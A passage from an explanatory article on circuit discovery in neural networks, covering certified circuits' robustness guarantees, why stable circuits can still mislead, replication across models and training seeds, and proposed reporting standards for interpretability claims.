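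The guarantee covers changes to the dataset. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r prompts. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove every affected prompt, and the discovery algorithm then receives exactly the same data as before. The edits can therefore lower a component's share by at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.6, one edit can reduce a share of 95% to no less than 55%, so a majority of runs still includes the component. In general, the majority can't reverse for any number of edits up to:

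r = ln(1.5 − t) / ln p, rounded down

The paper's theorem states that the certified decision stays the same, but its proof shows only that the majority does. A share of 55% is still a majority but is below the 95% cut-off, so a rerun on the edited data could abstain on that component.

The experiments covered image models and GPT-2 small. For IOI, the researchers used 100 prompts and a deletion probability (p) of 0.95, so each run used five prompts on average. With t = 0.9, the guarantee covers nine edits. The certified circuit reached 100% accuracy on held-out prompts with 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30.0% for ordinary EAP-IG. For each language task and test set, the researchers reported the best of nine combinations of p and t, which probably makes the certified circuits look somewhat better than they would on fresh data.

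In image models, Anani and colleagues repeated the search on unusual or distorted pictures, and certified circuits generally changed less than ordinary ones. Certification took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search because the program stored and reused each image's scores. For the language tasks, the main results don't include a new search on shifted prompts.

### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

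Voting and certification reduce variation between runs, but they don't correct an error that all the runs share. If every search uses zero ablation, they can all include a component whose constant output later layers need. If every search uses plain attribution patching, they can all miss a head with saturated attention. A component that every task needs will also recur across runs, even though it isn't specific to the behaviour.

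A stable circuit may also have passed a test that doesn't measure what the researchers want to know. On one set of difficult photographs, the full image model that Anani and colleagues studied was right 7% of the time, while their certified circuits scored 94%. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles. The high score shows that the circuit tends to predict its class, but not that it reproduces how the full model recognises that class.

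How an experimenter restores a circuit can also inflate its score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared two ways of testing the connections common to all conditions. Keeping only those connections gave accuracies of 12% to 62%, depending on the model. Keeping every output of any component with at least one such connection gave 51% to 99%. In Pythia-1.4B the difference was 85 percentage points. Two groups that find the same circuit could therefore disagree about whether it works if they restore it differently.

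### Other training runs and other models

Head numbers do not correspond between models, so replicating a finding about head 9.9 of GPT-2 small in another model requires comparing what the heads do. The experimenter looks for heads that copy the correct name and tests whether earlier heads influence where those heads attend.

Some evidence suggests that roles are more stable than the components that fill them. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the IOI circuit and another circuit through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The overall algorithm stayed the same while individual components changed. Their study compared whole heads and didn't test whether the changes in components affected what the circuits do.

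The copying experiments gave similar results across model sizes. In all five models, heads that attend to the previous token were more common among the connections shared by every condition than elsewhere. In the four larger models, the same was true of heads that attend to the token to be copied. These two kinds of head form the known mechanism for copying a sequence. Results don't always agree across models, since Wang and colleagues found influential heads in GPT-2 medium that attended to neither name.

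There is less evidence on training seeds. For the control task with two rules, the researchers trained ten small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Seven learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. In six of those, ablating attention heads reduced accuracy on one rule and ablating MLP blocks reduced it on the other, as expected. The seventh didn't show this separation. Models trained on the same data can therefore reach nearly perfect accuracy but differ in how they divide the rules between attention heads and MLP blocks.

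### A reporting standard for a screen

1. The exact model, the code and the point of intervention. The wrong hook gave Huang an entirely different top five.
2. The prompt templates, the corrupted versions and the number of prompts removed. Zhang and Nanda detected largely different heads after changing which names they edited.
3. The replacement value, with results from a second one for the candidates. Li and Janson found that zero ablation can greatly inflate a component's score.
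4. The metric, with unnormalised effects. In IOI, probability missed a head that the logit difference detected.
5. The signed effect and standard error for every component. In Xu's model, heads with small individual effects belonged to a group that mattered a great deal.
6. Effects measured by individual ablation on new prompts. The estimates that Bair and colleagues made from 100 group ablations missed most of the top five heads from a full single-head screen.

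### A reporting standard for a circuit claim

1. The range of prompts and answers that the claim covers. The animacy circuits were stable across samples but failed when both the prompts and the target words changed.
2. The rule that set the circuit's size, with results at several sizes. In Mahale's study, sizes from 10 to 10,000 connections accounted for much of the disagreement.
3. Every setting tried, including those that produced no circuit. More than half of Mahale's specifications produced none, and the losses were concentrated in three of the four metrics.
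4. The overlap between at least three searches, along with the highest overlap that the circuits' sizes allow. Without that maximum, Mahale's median of 4% looks like almost complete disagreement.
5. The ablation method, and whether the test keeps only the selected connections or all outputs of the selected components. That choice alone changed accuracy by up to 85 points in the copying experiments.
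6. Each circuit's performance on the prompts used to find the others, and any agreement between circuits corrected for chance. In the copying experiments, overlap suggested separate mechanisms and the transfer tests did not.
7. The roles tested, and the models in which researchers tested them. Some influential heads in GPT-2 medium don't behave like the name movers of GPT-2 small.
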